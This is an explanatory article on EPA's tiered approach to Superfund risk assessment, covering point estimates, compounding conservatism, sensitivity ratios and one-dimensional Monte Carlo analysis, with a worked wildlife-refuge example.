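# Tiered escalation from point estimates to probabilistic analysis in Superfund risk assessment

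## What Superfund risk assessment decides and why it has tiers

Superfund is the United States programme that cleans up abandoned or uncontrolled hazardous-waste sites. The name also refers to the law that created it, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, chooses a long-term cleanup for a site, it needs an estimate of the harm that the contamination could do to people and wildlife. That estimate can be a single number from a short equation, or it can come from a computer simulation of thousands of hypothetical residents. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund*, Volume III Part A, published in December 2001, arranges the methods in three tiers of increasing complexity. The person who makes the site decision can stop at any tier once the results are good enough to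 decide on.

### The law and the decision

The 1980 law taxed the chemical and petroleum industries, raising $1.6 billion over five years, according to EPA's *Superfund* overview. The money went into a trust fund for sites where nobody could identify a responsible party (a company or person potentially liable for the cleanup). Where a viable responsible party exists, EPA can make it do the work or reimburse the government. The law authorises removals, for releases that need prompt attention, and long-term remedial actions, for dangers that are serious but not immediately life-threatening. The 2001 guidance concerns remedial actions, which EPA can carry out only at sites on its National Priorities List.

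A remedial action normally follows a remedial investigation and a linked feasibility study, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy* requires. In the investigation, the lead agency studies the site and the waste, works out how contaminants could reach people, and conducts a baseline risk assessment, which assumes no cleanup and no restrictions on the use of the site. In the feasibility study, the agency develops and compares possible remedies, including doing nothing.

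EPA uses the risk estimate mainly to decide whether a site needs a cleanup and, if so, how far the cleanup must go. The estimate does not determine the remedy, which EPA chooses later by judging the options against nine criteria, including cost, long-term effectiveness and acceptance by the local community.

For cancer, both answers depend on the Superfund risk range. The regulation generally treats as acceptable an exposure that gives an individual an upper-bound excess lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. "Excess" means additional to the cancer risk that the person would face without the site. Clay (1991), in *Role of the Baseline Risk Assessment in Superfund Remedy Selection Decisions*, a memorandum to EPA's regional waste directors, explained how to use the two ends of the range. If the total site risk to a highly exposed individual is above 1 in 10,000, action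 is generally warranted. Below that figure it generally is not, unless the contamination exceeds a standard such as a drinking-water limit, or threatens wildlife or some harm to people other than cancer. (For those other harms, the assessor divides the estimated dose by a reference dose, and a ratio above 1 is a reason to act.)

Once EPA has decided to act, however, it prefers a cleanup that reaches the more protective end of the range. The regulation makes 1 in 1,000,000 the starting point for cleanup goals where other legal standards are missing or not protective enough. As a result, a site with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 may stay as it is, while a site at 1 in 5,000 may get a cleanup that takes its risk far below 1 in 20,000. A great deal of money can therefore depend on whether an estimate falls above or below 1 in 10,000.

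Clay wrote that the upper boundary "is not a discrete line". EPA may accept a risk slightly above 1 in 10,000 if site conditions justify it, and Clay included any remaining uncertainties among those conditions. But he also wrote that a risk manager may order action at a lower risk because the results are uncertain. The risk manager is the person or body that makes the site decision, from the remedial project manager up to senior EPA managers. The risk assessor is the specialist who does or reviews the analysis. Uncertainty can therefore support either accepting a higher risk or acting on a lower one, and the memorandum contains no rule for choosing between them. Near the boundary, a risk manager would want to know how uncertain the estimate is and where the uncertainty comes from.

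### Variability, uncertainty and the person to protect

The calculation behind a cancer risk is short. For contaminated drinking water it runs:

daily intake = (concentration × litres drunk per day × days of exposure per year × years of exposure) ÷ (body weight × averaging time)

cancer risk = daily intake × slope factor

The averaging time for a carcinogen is a 70-year lifetime, in days. The slope factor is the chemical's potency, expressed as the added lifetime risk per unit of daily dose.

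People who drink water from the same source, with the same contaminant concentration, do not all face the same risk, because they drink different amounts, have different body weights, stay in the area for different lengths of time, and differ in genetic resistance to the chemical. EPA uses this example to explain variability, which means real differences between people, places or times. In one distribution that EPA cites for tap water in the United States, about half the population drinks more than 1 litre a day and about a tenth drinks more than 2 litres. More study, such as a larger survey, can describe variability better but cannot reduce it.

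Uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more study may reduce. An assessor can be very sure that people drink different amounts of water without knowing how much the amounts vary. EPA sorts uncertainty by where it enters the assessment: in the value of an input, as when a sampling plan produced only a few soil samples; in the model, as when an equation leaves out an important variable; or in the scenario, as when the assessor has missed a whole route of exposure.

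The same data can contain both variability and uncertainty. Suppose a workplace has a contaminant in its air, and a survey records how many hours each worker spends indoors. Variability is the spread of hours among the workers, while uncertainty is the possible error in the average that comes from surveying a limited number of them.

Uncertainty and variability call for different responses. A risk manager can reduce uncertainty by paying for more samples or a local survey. Variability requires the manager to choose whom to protect, because a concentration that is acceptable for the average resident may not be acceptable for someone who drinks twice as much water for thirty years.

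Superfund risk assessments use two standard descriptions of exposure. Central tendency exposure is the exposure of an average or typical person, usually the population mean or median. Reasonable maximum exposure (RME) is the highest exposure that EPA reasonably expects at a site, well above the average but still possible. Superfund decisions generally rely on the RME. Assessments also report the central tendency exposure, and the gap between the two gives a first indication of how much exposure varies from person to person.

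To calculate an RME risk from groundwater, an assessor who uses EPA's defaults combines high inputs (2 litres of water a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years) with an average body weight of 70 kg. Each choice is easy to defend, but the result doesn't show how many people have a higher risk. EPA acknowledged that an RME risk calculated this way could be the 90th percentile of the risk distribution, the 99.9th, or some other percentile. One person in ten has a risk above the 90th percentile, but only one in a thousand has a risk above the 99.9th.

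In a Monte Carlo simulation, the assessor replaces some or all of the fixed exposure inputs with probability distributions. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. EPA suggests picturing each repetition as one person and the whole set as a population. The first person might drink 2 litres a day and weigh 65 kg, and the second might drink 1 litre and weigh 72 kg. If everything else were equal, the first would have about 2.2 times the risk of the second. The results form a distribution that shows what share of the simulated population exceeds any given risk. EPA treats the 90th to 99.9th percentiles of that distribution as the RME range, from which the risk manager selects the RME risk.

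The simulation is only as reliable as the distributions the assessor enters. It also uses the same equation as the point estimate, so it shares any error in that equation. In human health assessments, EPA keeps the toxicity value fixed because it wants national agreement on each chemical before anyone applies probabilistic methods to toxicity at single sites. The resulting risk distribution therefore covers differences in exposure but not in how people react to a dose.

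### How the guidance came about

Stanislaw Ulam used Monte Carlo analysis at Los Alamos in 1946, in early work on the hydrogen bomb, long before anyone used it at waste sites. In its 1989 Superfund manual for human health, Volume I of the same series, EPA described a point-estimate approach. EPA asked assessors to consider variability and uncertainty, but for most inputs they could only describe these in words.

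Probabilistic analysis became more practical as computers got faster. By 2001 a desktop computer could do in minutes what had taken days a few years earlier. EPA's Region 3 office, in Philadelphia, issued guidance on Monte Carlo simulation in 1994, and Region 8, in Denver, followed in 1995. In May 1997 EPA adopted an agency-wide policy that accepted probabilistic analysis, subject to eight conditions on documentation and method, but did not recommend it for every assessment. The policy called for a tiered approach that moves from simpler to more complex analysis "as the risk management situation requires", and Superfund's three tiers of 2001 apply that approach.

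EPA announced a draft for public comment in February 2000, had a panel of outside experts review it that November, and published the final text in December 2001. Most of the writers came from the Superfund office at headquarters and from the regions. They wrote that a primary purpose was to "help prevent misuse and misinterpretation" of probabilistic assessment, so the document restricts how the method is used as well as encouraging its use.

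| Tier | Tool | What it describes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Point estimate | Variability, roughly, through separate central tendency and RME figures | Single risk figures to compare with the risk level of concern |
| 2 | One-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis | Normally variability, in full; uncertainty only in part, through repeated runs | One distribution of risk across the population |
| 3 | Two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis or other advanced models | Variability and uncertainty, kept separate | A distribution of risk with a range around each percentile |

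The risk manager decides whether a site needs action by comparing the risk estimate with a figure called the risk level of concern. Each analysis leads to a decision point, where the risk manager either stops or asks for more work. Techniques are only loosely tied to tiers. EPA advises using a Tier 3 technique straight after the point estimate if it would help, provided that someone has thought the step through and written down the reasons.

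### Why not run the fullest analysis everywhere?

Every assessment includes Tier 1. Escalation, the move to a more complex tier, must be justified. EPA weighs the benefit of a more complex analysis against the extra time and resources it requires and the difficulty of explaining the result. This approach is consistent with the regulation, which calls for studies whose scope and detail suit the complexity of the site's problems.

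A probabilistic analysis often gives a fuller picture of the risk, but under EPA's scheme this is a benefit only if it could change or improve what the risk manager does. If a reliable point estimate is far above the level of concern, a distribution will probably not change the decision to act, though it may still help to set the cleanup level. A distribution may be very useful when it is unclear whether action is needed.

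Besides time and money, probabilistic assessment takes more effort to explain. In 2001, EPA expected most participants to be new to the method, and a Superfund decision has to make sense to residents as well as specialists. A single number is easier to explain, although people tend to take it as "the answer" and forget how uncertain it is. A distribution shows more of what assessors do and do not know, which can build trust, but if it is explained badly, it can also create mistrust of the assessment and the decision. EPA also worried that a basic mistake could go unnoticed in a complicated model, and that such a model could look more accurate than it is where data are sparse.

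The 2001 guidance is advisory. Its disclaimer states that it is not a regulation, that it cannot impose legally binding requirements on EPA, the states or the regulated community, and that EPA's decision makers may depart from it case by case. The baseline risk assessment and the risk range, however, are part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The provision that requires the assessment does not mention tiers or Monte Carlo analysis.

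### Where the guidance stands in 2025 and 2026

EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* page, last updated in September 2025, still carries the full text and describes the tiered approach in the present tense. EPA writes on its *Superfund Risk Assessment* page that Volume III "continues to be used", whereas other guidance has replaced Volume II, on ecological risk. EPA also keeps the 1997 policy online.

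EPA probably never issued the companion workbook, Part B of Volume III. In 2001 it expected to publish the workbook "in the near future", with case studies and examples. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund Volume 3 Part A* page, as archived in May 2009, lists only the chapters and appendices of Part A, and the current page has no Part B of Volume III either. (The "Part B" on EPA's present list belongs to Volume I, dates from 1991 and deals with cleanup goals.) If the workbook was never issued, that is a loss for practitioners, because its examples were to show the tiers applied to actual sites.

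President Trump's May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science", published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), could affect the guidance indirectly. The order does not name Superfund, and its instruction to review earlier agency actions covers only those between January 20, 2021 and January 20, 2025, which excludes the 2001 guidance. But its rules on the use of science apply to agency decisions generally, and two are relevant to Superfund practice. Staff must document uncertainties, including how uncertainty propagates through any models they use. They should also rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the action.

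The rule on uncertainty seems to favour the higher tiers, since a point estimate gives little quantitative information about how uncertainty passes through the equation. But it doesn't require a simulation, because uncertainty can be documented in words. The rule on precaution may give responsible parties an argument against RME figures that combine several high-end inputs. EPA could reply that the RME is by definition an exposure it reasonably expects. A Tier 2 analysis showing where the figure falls in the risk distribution would be useful evidence for either side.

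EPA has reported on its efforts to carry out the order in *2025 GSS Implementation* (2026) and *2026 GSS Implementation Report* (2026). EPA's *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026) cites the order and discusses risk assessment across the agency. That wider effort may yet change Superfund practice.

The other development is the end of EPA's Office of Research and Development. EPA announced a reorganisation on May 2, 2025 and staff cuts on July 18 (Congressional Research Service, *EPA's Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development*, 2025). In July, EPA also announced that it was eliminating the office (AP, *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*, 2025). A new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions opened in October (Willson, Bogardus and Borst, *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office*, 2025).

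The Superfund office developed the 2001 guidance, so eliminating EPA's research office did not remove the office responsible for the tiers. It is a greater threat to the data that assessments use. The research office produced the handbook of exposure data from which assessors take figures such as water intake. It also housed the Integrated Risk Information System, a programme that determined the health effects of individual chemicals and to which EPA still directs Superfund assessors for toxicity values. Harvard EELP's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development*, updated in February 2026, found it unclear how the reorganisation would affect that programme. Toxicity values enter the risk equation at every tier, and human health assessments treat them as fixed numbers, so a more elaborate simulation of exposure would not make up for an outdated toxicity value.

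## Tier 1: the point estimate and what it can settle

Every Superfund risk assessment begins with a point estimate, a risk figure that the assessor calculates from one value for each input. The assessor needs no special software, and the arithmetic for one chemical in one water supply takes a few minutes. At some sites, the risk manager needs no further analysis.

### The calculation, step by step

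Suppose a household well contains a carcinogen at 0.005 milligrams per litre, and the chemical's slope factor is 0.1 per mg/kg-day (milligrams of chemical per kilogram of body weight per day). Both figures are illustrative. The defaults in force when EPA issued the 2001 guidance supply the rest: an adult of 70 kg who drinks 2 litres a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years. (In 2014 EPA's Superfund programme moved to 80 kg, 2.5 litres a day and 26 years, which would lower the result by about 5%.)

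1. At 0.005 mg per litre, 2 litres contain 0.01 mg, which is the dose on each day of exposure.
2. Over 350 days a year for 30 years, the person swallows 105 mg.
3. Dividing by 70 kg gives 1.5 mg per kilogram of body weight.
4. Dividing by the averaging time, 25,550 days (70 years × 365), gives a lifetime average of about 0.000059 mg/kg-day.
5. Multiplying by the slope factor gives a cancer risk of about 0.0000059.

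In one line:

intake = (0.005 × 2 × 350 × 30) ÷ (70 × 25,550) = 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ mg/kg-day

risk = 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 5.9 × 10⁻⁶

The estimated risk is about 6 in 1,000,000, which is within the Superfund risk range of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. EPA generally acts above the upper end of that range. Because the equation is linear, the concentration would have to be about 17 times higher, or about 0.085 mg per litre, for the estimate to reach that level.

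For harms other than cancer, EPA averages the dose over the period of exposure instead of a lifetime. The number of years is then in both the numerator and the denominator of the dose equation and cancels out, so someone who drinks the water for five years has the same hazard quotient (estimated dose divided by reference dose) as someone who drinks it for thirty.

Sites usually have several chemicals and several routes of exposure, such as drinking water and swallowed soil. The assessor repeats the calculation for each and adds the results.

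### Average inputs, high-end inputs and the concentration

The RME defaults mix average and high-end values, while a central tendency estimate uses central values throughout. If the person in the example drank 1 litre a day for 10 years and nothing else changed, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000,000, a sixth of the RME figure.

Concentration gets different treatment, because the assessor has only a limited number of samples from which to estimate the average. EPA's usual answer is the 95% upper confidence limit on the mean, a figure set high enough that the true average is unlikely to exceed it. If EPA sampled the site again and again and calculated the limit each time, about 95 in 100 of the limits would be at or above the true average. For measurements that roughly follow a bell curve, the formula is:

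upper limit = sample mean + t × (standard deviation ÷ √number of samples)

Here t is a multiplier from standard statistical tables, about 1.83 for ten samples. Ten samples with a mean of 0.004 mg per litre and a standard deviation of 0.0017 give a limit of about 0.005, the concentration in the example. Forty samples with the same mean and standard deviation would lower the limit to about 0.0045 and the risk estimate by about a tenth. EPA lists weak incentives to collect better data as a drawback of point estimates, but here whoever pays for more sampling can expect a lower estimate if the mean stays the same.

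The limit is easy to confuse with the 95th percentile of the samples. *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, a staff paper (EPA, 2004), shows how far a mean and a 95th percentile can differ. In its example, 97 of 100 soil samples contain 1 part per million of a pollutant, and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, while the mean is 19.47, which the paper mistakenly gives as 1.947. EPA uses the mean because it assumes that a resident is equally likely to be anywhere in the contaminated area, so exposure to high and low spots averages out over the years.

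EPA uses the same upper confidence limit on the mean contaminant concentration in both the central tendency and reasonable maximum exposure (RME) estimates. The gap between the two estimates therefore reflects differences between people, not uncertainty from sampling.

### Why a first estimate should err high

For most other uncertain inputs in Tier 1, EPA tends to choose values that are more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. This is logical in a screening step. Suppose the assessor can be confident that the estimate is at least as high as the true risk to the person EPA wants to protect. If the estimate is below the level of concern, the true risk must be too, and the risk manager can stop. If the estimate is above that level, the true risk could be above or below it.

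An unbiased estimate would be closer to the truth on average but would make a worse screen. If such estimates were too low half the time, a site just above the level of concern would pass about half the time. The mistake would probably go unnoticed because a pass ends the assessment, and residents might drink the water for decades. A false alarm, by contrast, can lead to a second look with better data or a better method.

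An industry coalition once compared EPA's Superfund estimates to inflated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix that one committee member wrote for colleagues who shared the view, turned the comparison round. A traveller would much rather be ten minutes early for a plane than ten minutes late, so she allows extra time. (The full committee did not endorse the appendix, and a competing one argued against it.)

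This reasoning holds only if the estimate errs high and a failed screen leads to a second look. A generous allowance for water intake will not necessarily make up for a missed route of exposure or a slope factor that is too low. And in Superfund, a failed screen need not lead to a second look, because the risk manager can order a cleanup based on Tier 1 alone if the estimate is clearly above the level of concern and confidence in it is high. The size of the overestimate then matters, because it is hard to say what "clearly above" means without some bound on it. If an assessor knew that the estimate was at most ten times too high, any result more than ten times the level of concern would settle the question.

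### How far stacked caution overshoots

Critics call the problem compounding conservatism. Each cautious input looks reasonable, but the equation multiplies them together. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out in *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article on federal regulation of health risks, that if an assessor sets each of five independent factors at twice its expected value and multiplies them, the result is 32 times the expected risk.

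Much of the exaggeration they described was in the toxicity estimate. For instance, converting a mouse dose to a human one by surface area instead of body weight raised the estimated risk about 13-fold. In Superfund, any such exaggeration would be in the slope factor, which is fixed, so simulating exposure would not remove it.

The effect can be calculated for the exposure inputs. In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) showed that multiplying several independent inputs, each set at a given upper percentile, produces a risk at a higher percentile. He illustrated this with lognormal inputs, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If n inputs are equally variable and each is z standard deviations above its median on the log scale, the sum is nz of those standard deviations above its own median. But the standard deviation of the sum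 is only √n times that of a single input, so the result is z√n standard deviations above the median. For two inputs at the 95th percentile, z is 1.645 and z√n is 2.33, which corresponds to the 99th percentile.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two ways to measure the overshoot. The first is the ratio of the point estimate to the simulated risk at the percentile the assessor was aiming for. The second is the percentile that the point estimate actually reaches. The table applies both measures to independent inputs, each as variable as tap-water intake in the distribution EPA cites for the United States.

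| Inputs set at the 95th percentile | Percentile of risk reached | Ratio to the true 95th-percentile risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1.0 |
| 2 | 99th | 1.7 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 3.3 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 6.6 |

The two measures can give very different impressions. If the inputs barely varied from person to person, three of them together would still put the estimate at the 99.8th percentile, but it might be only about 20% too high. Cullen also examined five simulations from the literature and found dramatic compounding in some and a less notable effect in others.

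Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the effect was large enough to defeat EPA's own policy. They described that policy as allowing no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed to face a risk above the goal after a cleanup, and argued that EPA's prescribed methods and exposure factors led to cleanups much more protective than that. Part of this dispute is about definitions. Burmaster and Harris aimed for roughly the 90th to 95th percentile, whereas the RME range in the 2001 guidance runs up to the 99.9th. Three inputs combined as in the table would far exceed their target but still fall within EPA's range.

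The drinking-water example is milder. Two litres a day is close to the 90th percentile of tap-water intake. If 30 years were also the 90th percentile of exposure duration, and duration varied as much as intake, combining them would put the estimate at about the 96th percentile, or somewhat lower if body weight varied too.

*Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) provides the largest set of figures, with recalculated risks for 141 Superfund sites. EPA's cautious values for concentration, exposure duration and ingestion rate gave risk estimates 27 times higher than mean values did. With mean values, more than 40% of the sites that required a cleanup would have moved into the range where cleanup is discretionary.

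Part of the factor of 27 is intentional, however, because EPA means the RME to be well above the average. The study's comparison does not separate that part from the accidental overshoot. Nearly 60% of the sites that required a cleanup would still have required one with mean values, so the dispute over these inputs did not affect the decision to act at those sites. The figures are also old. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate*, a critical review of Hamilton and Viscusi's work on the programme, observed that many of the issues they raised had since been addressed, though not always in ways they would like.

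EPA answered the charge in its 2004 staff paper. It accepted the arithmetic of compounding for inputs with the same variability and shape, but said that real inputs rarely match. When one input varies far more than the others, the percentile of the resulting risk depends mostly on the value chosen for that input. This is correct, as a small calculation with two lognormal inputs shows. The wide input has a 95th percentile about 12 times its median, and the narrow input has a 95th percentile only 1.4 times its median. Setting the narrow input at its 95th percentile and the wide one at its median gives a risk at about the 59th percentile. Setting both at their 95th percentiles gives a risk at only the 97th.

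EPA then argued that Superfund resembles the first case, because concentrations vary a great deal and the assessor uses their mean. This part of the reply is less convincing. EPA chooses the mean on the assumption that residents move around the site, so that the high and low spots average out. If they do, concentration hardly differs from one resident to the next and adds little to the variation in risk between people. The percentile then depends on the other inputs, several of which are high-end values.

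The National Academies appendix offers a different defence. For a very uncertain quantity, a few extreme possibilities can raise the mean so much that a high percentile is barely above it, or even below it. If an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. Multiplying several such percentiles need not overshoot the mean by much. This may be true of toxicity, but it isn't true of water intake, where the 95th percentile is more than twice the mean.

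Stacking high values exaggerates risk less when the inputs rise together, as when the people who drink the most water also stay the longest. For the same reason, a Monte Carlo analysis that wrongly treats such inputs as independent can underestimate risk. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments*, a 1995 symposium paper, warned that these simulations can be overly optimistic when the analyst lacks information about correlations.

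An assessor therefore has no standard correction to apply to a point estimate. As EPA acknowledged in 2001, the percentile of an RME point estimate is unknown because the equation combines central and high-end inputs. EPA expects the estimate to fall somewhere in the high end when the terms in the denominator, such as adult body weight, vary little. In 2004, EPA again acknowledged that the percentile is unknown, a few lines after concluding that its combined defaults do not exaggerate risk. That conclusion may be right for many sites, but a point estimate cannot confirm it for any particular one.

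### Finding the input that matters

When a Tier 1 result is too uncertain to act on, the next question is which input deserves more study. EPA's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), an appendix to the guidance, describes a simple test called the sensitivity ratio:

sensitivity ratio = percentage change in risk ÷ percentage change in input

The assessor changes one input, usually by 5%, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the risk. For the drinking-water equation, the result is known in advance. Raising water intake by 5% raises the risk by 5%, so the ratio of the percentage change in risk to the percentage change in input is 1. The same is true of concentration, exposure frequency, exposure duration and the slope factor, because the equation multiplies all of these together. Body weight is in the denominator, so its ratio is negative, and the size of that ratio depends on how much the assessor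 changes body weight. A 5% increase gives −0.95 and a 50% increase gives −0.67.

The ratio cannot rank the inputs above the line because it leaves out how much each one varies. Exposure frequency cannot rise by more than about 4% from its default of 350 days, since a year has only 365. Water intake can easily be half the default, or well above it. EPA demonstrated the problem with a hypothetical group of workers who swallow a chemical in tap water and soil. It calculated the ratios for the hazard index (the sum of the hazard quotients), then ran a Monte Carlo simulation to see which inputs accounted for the differences between workers. These are the results for four of the inputs:

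| Input | Sensitivity ratio | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Sensitivity score | Share of variance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap-water intake | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Body weight | −0.89 | 0.16 | −0.14 | 5% |
| Exposure frequency | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3% |

Exposure frequency has the highest ratio but accounts for the smallest share of the variance. An assessor who relied on the ratio might have paid for a survey of how many days people work and learned very little from it.

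The ratio is better at identifying routes of exposure. Tap water contributed 87% of the hazard index in this example, and the inputs used only for that route have a ratio of 0.87. The two soil inputs, which are not in the table, have a ratio of 0.13. EPA therefore recommends the ratio for finding the dominant route, although the assessor could get the same answer by dividing the hazard from each route by the total. The ratio is more useful for complicated models whose inputs are not simply multiplied together, such as those that predict how a contaminant moves through groundwater.

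The sensitivity score in the table is a partial remedy. It multiplies the ratio by the input's standard deviation divided by its mean, so an input scores highly only if risk responds to it and it varies between people. In EPA's example, the same two inputs ranked highest by this score and in the simulation. But to calculate the score, the assessor needs to know how widely each input varies, which is some of the data that a Monte Carlo analysis requires.

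## Tier 2: one-dimensional Monte Carlo, with a worked site

Tier 2 is usually a one-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, which replaces some of the fixed inputs in the Tier 1 equation with probability distributions. An assessor who knows how widely each input varies already has most of the information needed for a simple simulation.

### How the simulation works

1. Choose the inputs that will vary. The assessor uses the sensitivity analysis to find the inputs with the most influence on risk and can leave the others as single values.
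2. Give each chosen input a distribution, with limits that rule out impossible values. Nobody, for example, can visit a site on more than 365 days a year.
3. Draw one value at random from each distribution. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the value at that percentile, so 0.5 gives the median and 0.95 gives the 95th percentile.
4. Put these values into the risk equation, along with the fixed inputs, and record the risk.
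5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Sort the results from lowest to highest. Out of 10,000, the 9,500th is the 95th percentile.
7. Run the whole simulation again with the same distributions and check that the important percentiles hardly move.

An assessor can look up the risk at a given percentile or the percentile of a given risk. In EPA's hypothetical example, the 90th percentile of risk is 0.92 in 1,000,000 and the 95th is 1.2 in 1,000,000. If the level of concern is 1 in 1,000,000, between 5% and 10% of the population has a risk above it.

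Choosing the distributions takes the most work. In 2001 EPA had default point values for many exposure inputs but did not recommend default distributions for any. For most inputs, nobody has surveyed the people at the site, so the assessor borrows data from a national survey or a published study and has to judge whether the people in it are similar enough to those at the site. National figures for body weight will usually do, but data on how many homegrown vegetables city dwellers eat would not suit a farming community in the Midwest. A large national survey may be more useful than a small or badly designed local one. If several studies disagree, EPA prefers a separate simulation for each over a single pooled distribution.

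The steps above also assume the inputs are independent. When two inputs are correlated, as body weight and skin area are, the assessor should link their draws. Otherwise the simulation will pair some very high body weights with very small skin areas.

The repeat run in step 7 tests numerical stability. Because the draws are random, two runs with identical inputs give slightly different percentiles, a difference that EPA calls "wobble". EPA sets no minimum number of repetitions but asks for enough to stabilize the percentile used for the decision. High percentiles need more repetitions because few results lie beyond them. Out of 10,000 results, 500 are above the 95th percentile but only 10 are above the 99.9th. For a risk distribution about as wide as the one in the wildlife-refuge example below, simple random sampling typically gives an error of about 1% at the 95th percentile and 6% at the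 99.9th. Many assessors reduce the error with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into equally likely slices and draws once from each slice.

A stable result can still be wrong. If the assessor has entered a bad distribution, every run will produce much the same bad answer.

### Why one run should not mix variability with uncertainty

In most Tier 2 analyses, every distribution describes variability. EPA advises against adding a distribution for uncertainty about the average soil concentration to the same run, and a simple case shows why.

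Suppose all the workers at a site have identical habits, and the soil data leave two equally likely values for the average concentration. Every worker's risk is 0.5 in 10,000 at the lower value and 1.5 in 10,000 at the higher. A simulation that draws a new concentration for each worker will put half the workforce above 1 in 10,000, but in reality either all the workers are above that level or none are. A risk manager who saw the simulated result might look for the half of the workforce that needs protection, when the sensible step would be to take more soil samples.

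In Tier 2, the analyst holds the uncertain quantity fixed during each run and changes it between runs. EPA demonstrates this with a hypothetical soil that contains 500 mg of a carcinogen per kilogram. Three studies give equally plausible high-end values for the amount of soil a person swallows: 50, 100 and 200 mg a day. The longest time anyone stays at the site is also uncertain, because a local survey found a maximum of 26 years while data from other places suggest it could be 40. EPA ran the simulation once with both values low, once with both in the middle and once with both high. The 95th percentile of risk ranged from about 7 to 35 in 1,000,000. The amount of soil swallowed accounts for a factor of four in that fivefold range, so the maximum stay has little effect.

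This method becomes impractical when many inputs are uncertain. For example, covering every combination of three values for each of five inputs would take 243 runs. A two-dimensional analysis in Tier 3 is easier in such cases.

The average concentration is uncertain but differs little from person to person. A Tier 2 run normally keeps it fixed at the upper confidence limit from Tier 1. But EPA warns that fixing an influential input at a very high value can shift the entire risk distribution upwards.

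### Preliminary distributions

Assessors often worry that they don't have enough data to choose distributions. EPA answers that if they have enough for a meaningful point estimate, with a central and an upper value for each input, they can usually do a preliminary run without collecting anything new. They choose a simple shape that fits the facts they have:

| Known facts | Preliminary distribution |
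|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | Uniform: every value between them is equally likely |
| Minimum, most likely value and maximum | Triangular: likelihood rises to a peak and then falls |
| Mean and standard deviation | Normal: the bell curve |

These shapes assume as little as possible beyond the known facts. EPA concedes that real data rarely follow a triangle, but a preliminary run is often meant mainly to find out which inputs matter, and a rough shape may be good enough for that. If an input barely affects the risk, the assessor has no reason to refine its distribution. For an input with a strong effect, the assessor can look for better data, or try several shapes and see whether the important percentile moves. If nobody can get better data, the analysis may have to end there. EPA still considers the results worth reporting, although the risk manager may then give more weight to the point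 estimate.

An assessor who sets the upper limit of a rough distribution at the largest value in a small sample will leave some people out, because the sample probably doesn't include the most extreme person in the population. This mistake most affects the high percentiles, on which Superfund decisions depend.

### The wildlife refuge in Tier 1

EPA illustrates the first two tiers with a hypothetical site, a 100-acre former federal facility that will become a wildlife refuge. The soil contains a carcinogen called ChemX. Fishery biologists will work in a 5-acre spill area, and ornithologists on the other 95 acres. The level of concern is a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Stakeholders, including refuge employees and environmental activists, worry about the workers' health, but they also worry that a cleanup could damage the habitat and eliminate jobs.

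EPA has 35 samples of surface soil, with concentrations in milligrams of ChemX per kilogram:

| | Inside the spill area | Outside the spill area |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 15 | 20 |
| Mean | 2,372 | 1,247 |
| Standard deviation | 5,348 | 1,121 |
| 95% upper confidence limit on the mean | 8,444 | 2,303 |

The upper limits come from Land's method, a formula for data whose logarithms follow a bell curve. When data are very skewed, Land's method can give a much higher limit than the simpler formula for data that follow a bell curve.

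Workers can swallow soil, absorb ChemX through the skin and breathe in dust. Dust contributes less than 1% of the risk, which leaves two routes. ChemX has the same slope factor for both, so a single equation covers them:

risk = concentration × (soil swallowed + skin area × soil stuck to skin × fraction absorbed) × days per year × years × slope factor ÷ (body weight × averaging time)

The reasonable maximum exposure (RME) estimate for a fishery biologist works out as follows.

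1. The biologist swallows 100 mg of soil a day.
2. Skin contact adds the equivalent of 66 mg (3,300 cm² of skin × 0.2 mg of soil per cm² × 0.1 absorbed), for a total of 166 mg.
3. At 8,444 mg/kg, 166 mg of soil contains 1.4 mg of ChemX.
4. Over 225 days a year for 25 years, the total dose is about 7,885 mg.
5. Dividing by a body weight of 70 kg and an averaging time of 25,550 days gives 0.0044 mg/kg-day.
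6. Multiplying by the slope factor, 0.055, gives a risk of 2.4 in 10,000.

The ornithologist's calculation differs only in the concentration, 2,303 mg/kg, and gives a risk of 0.66 in 10,000. EPA stops there for the area outside the spill because this cautious estimate is below the level of concern. Inside the spill area, the estimate is 2.4 times the level of concern, which EPA considers close enough that the information may not be sufficient for a decision.

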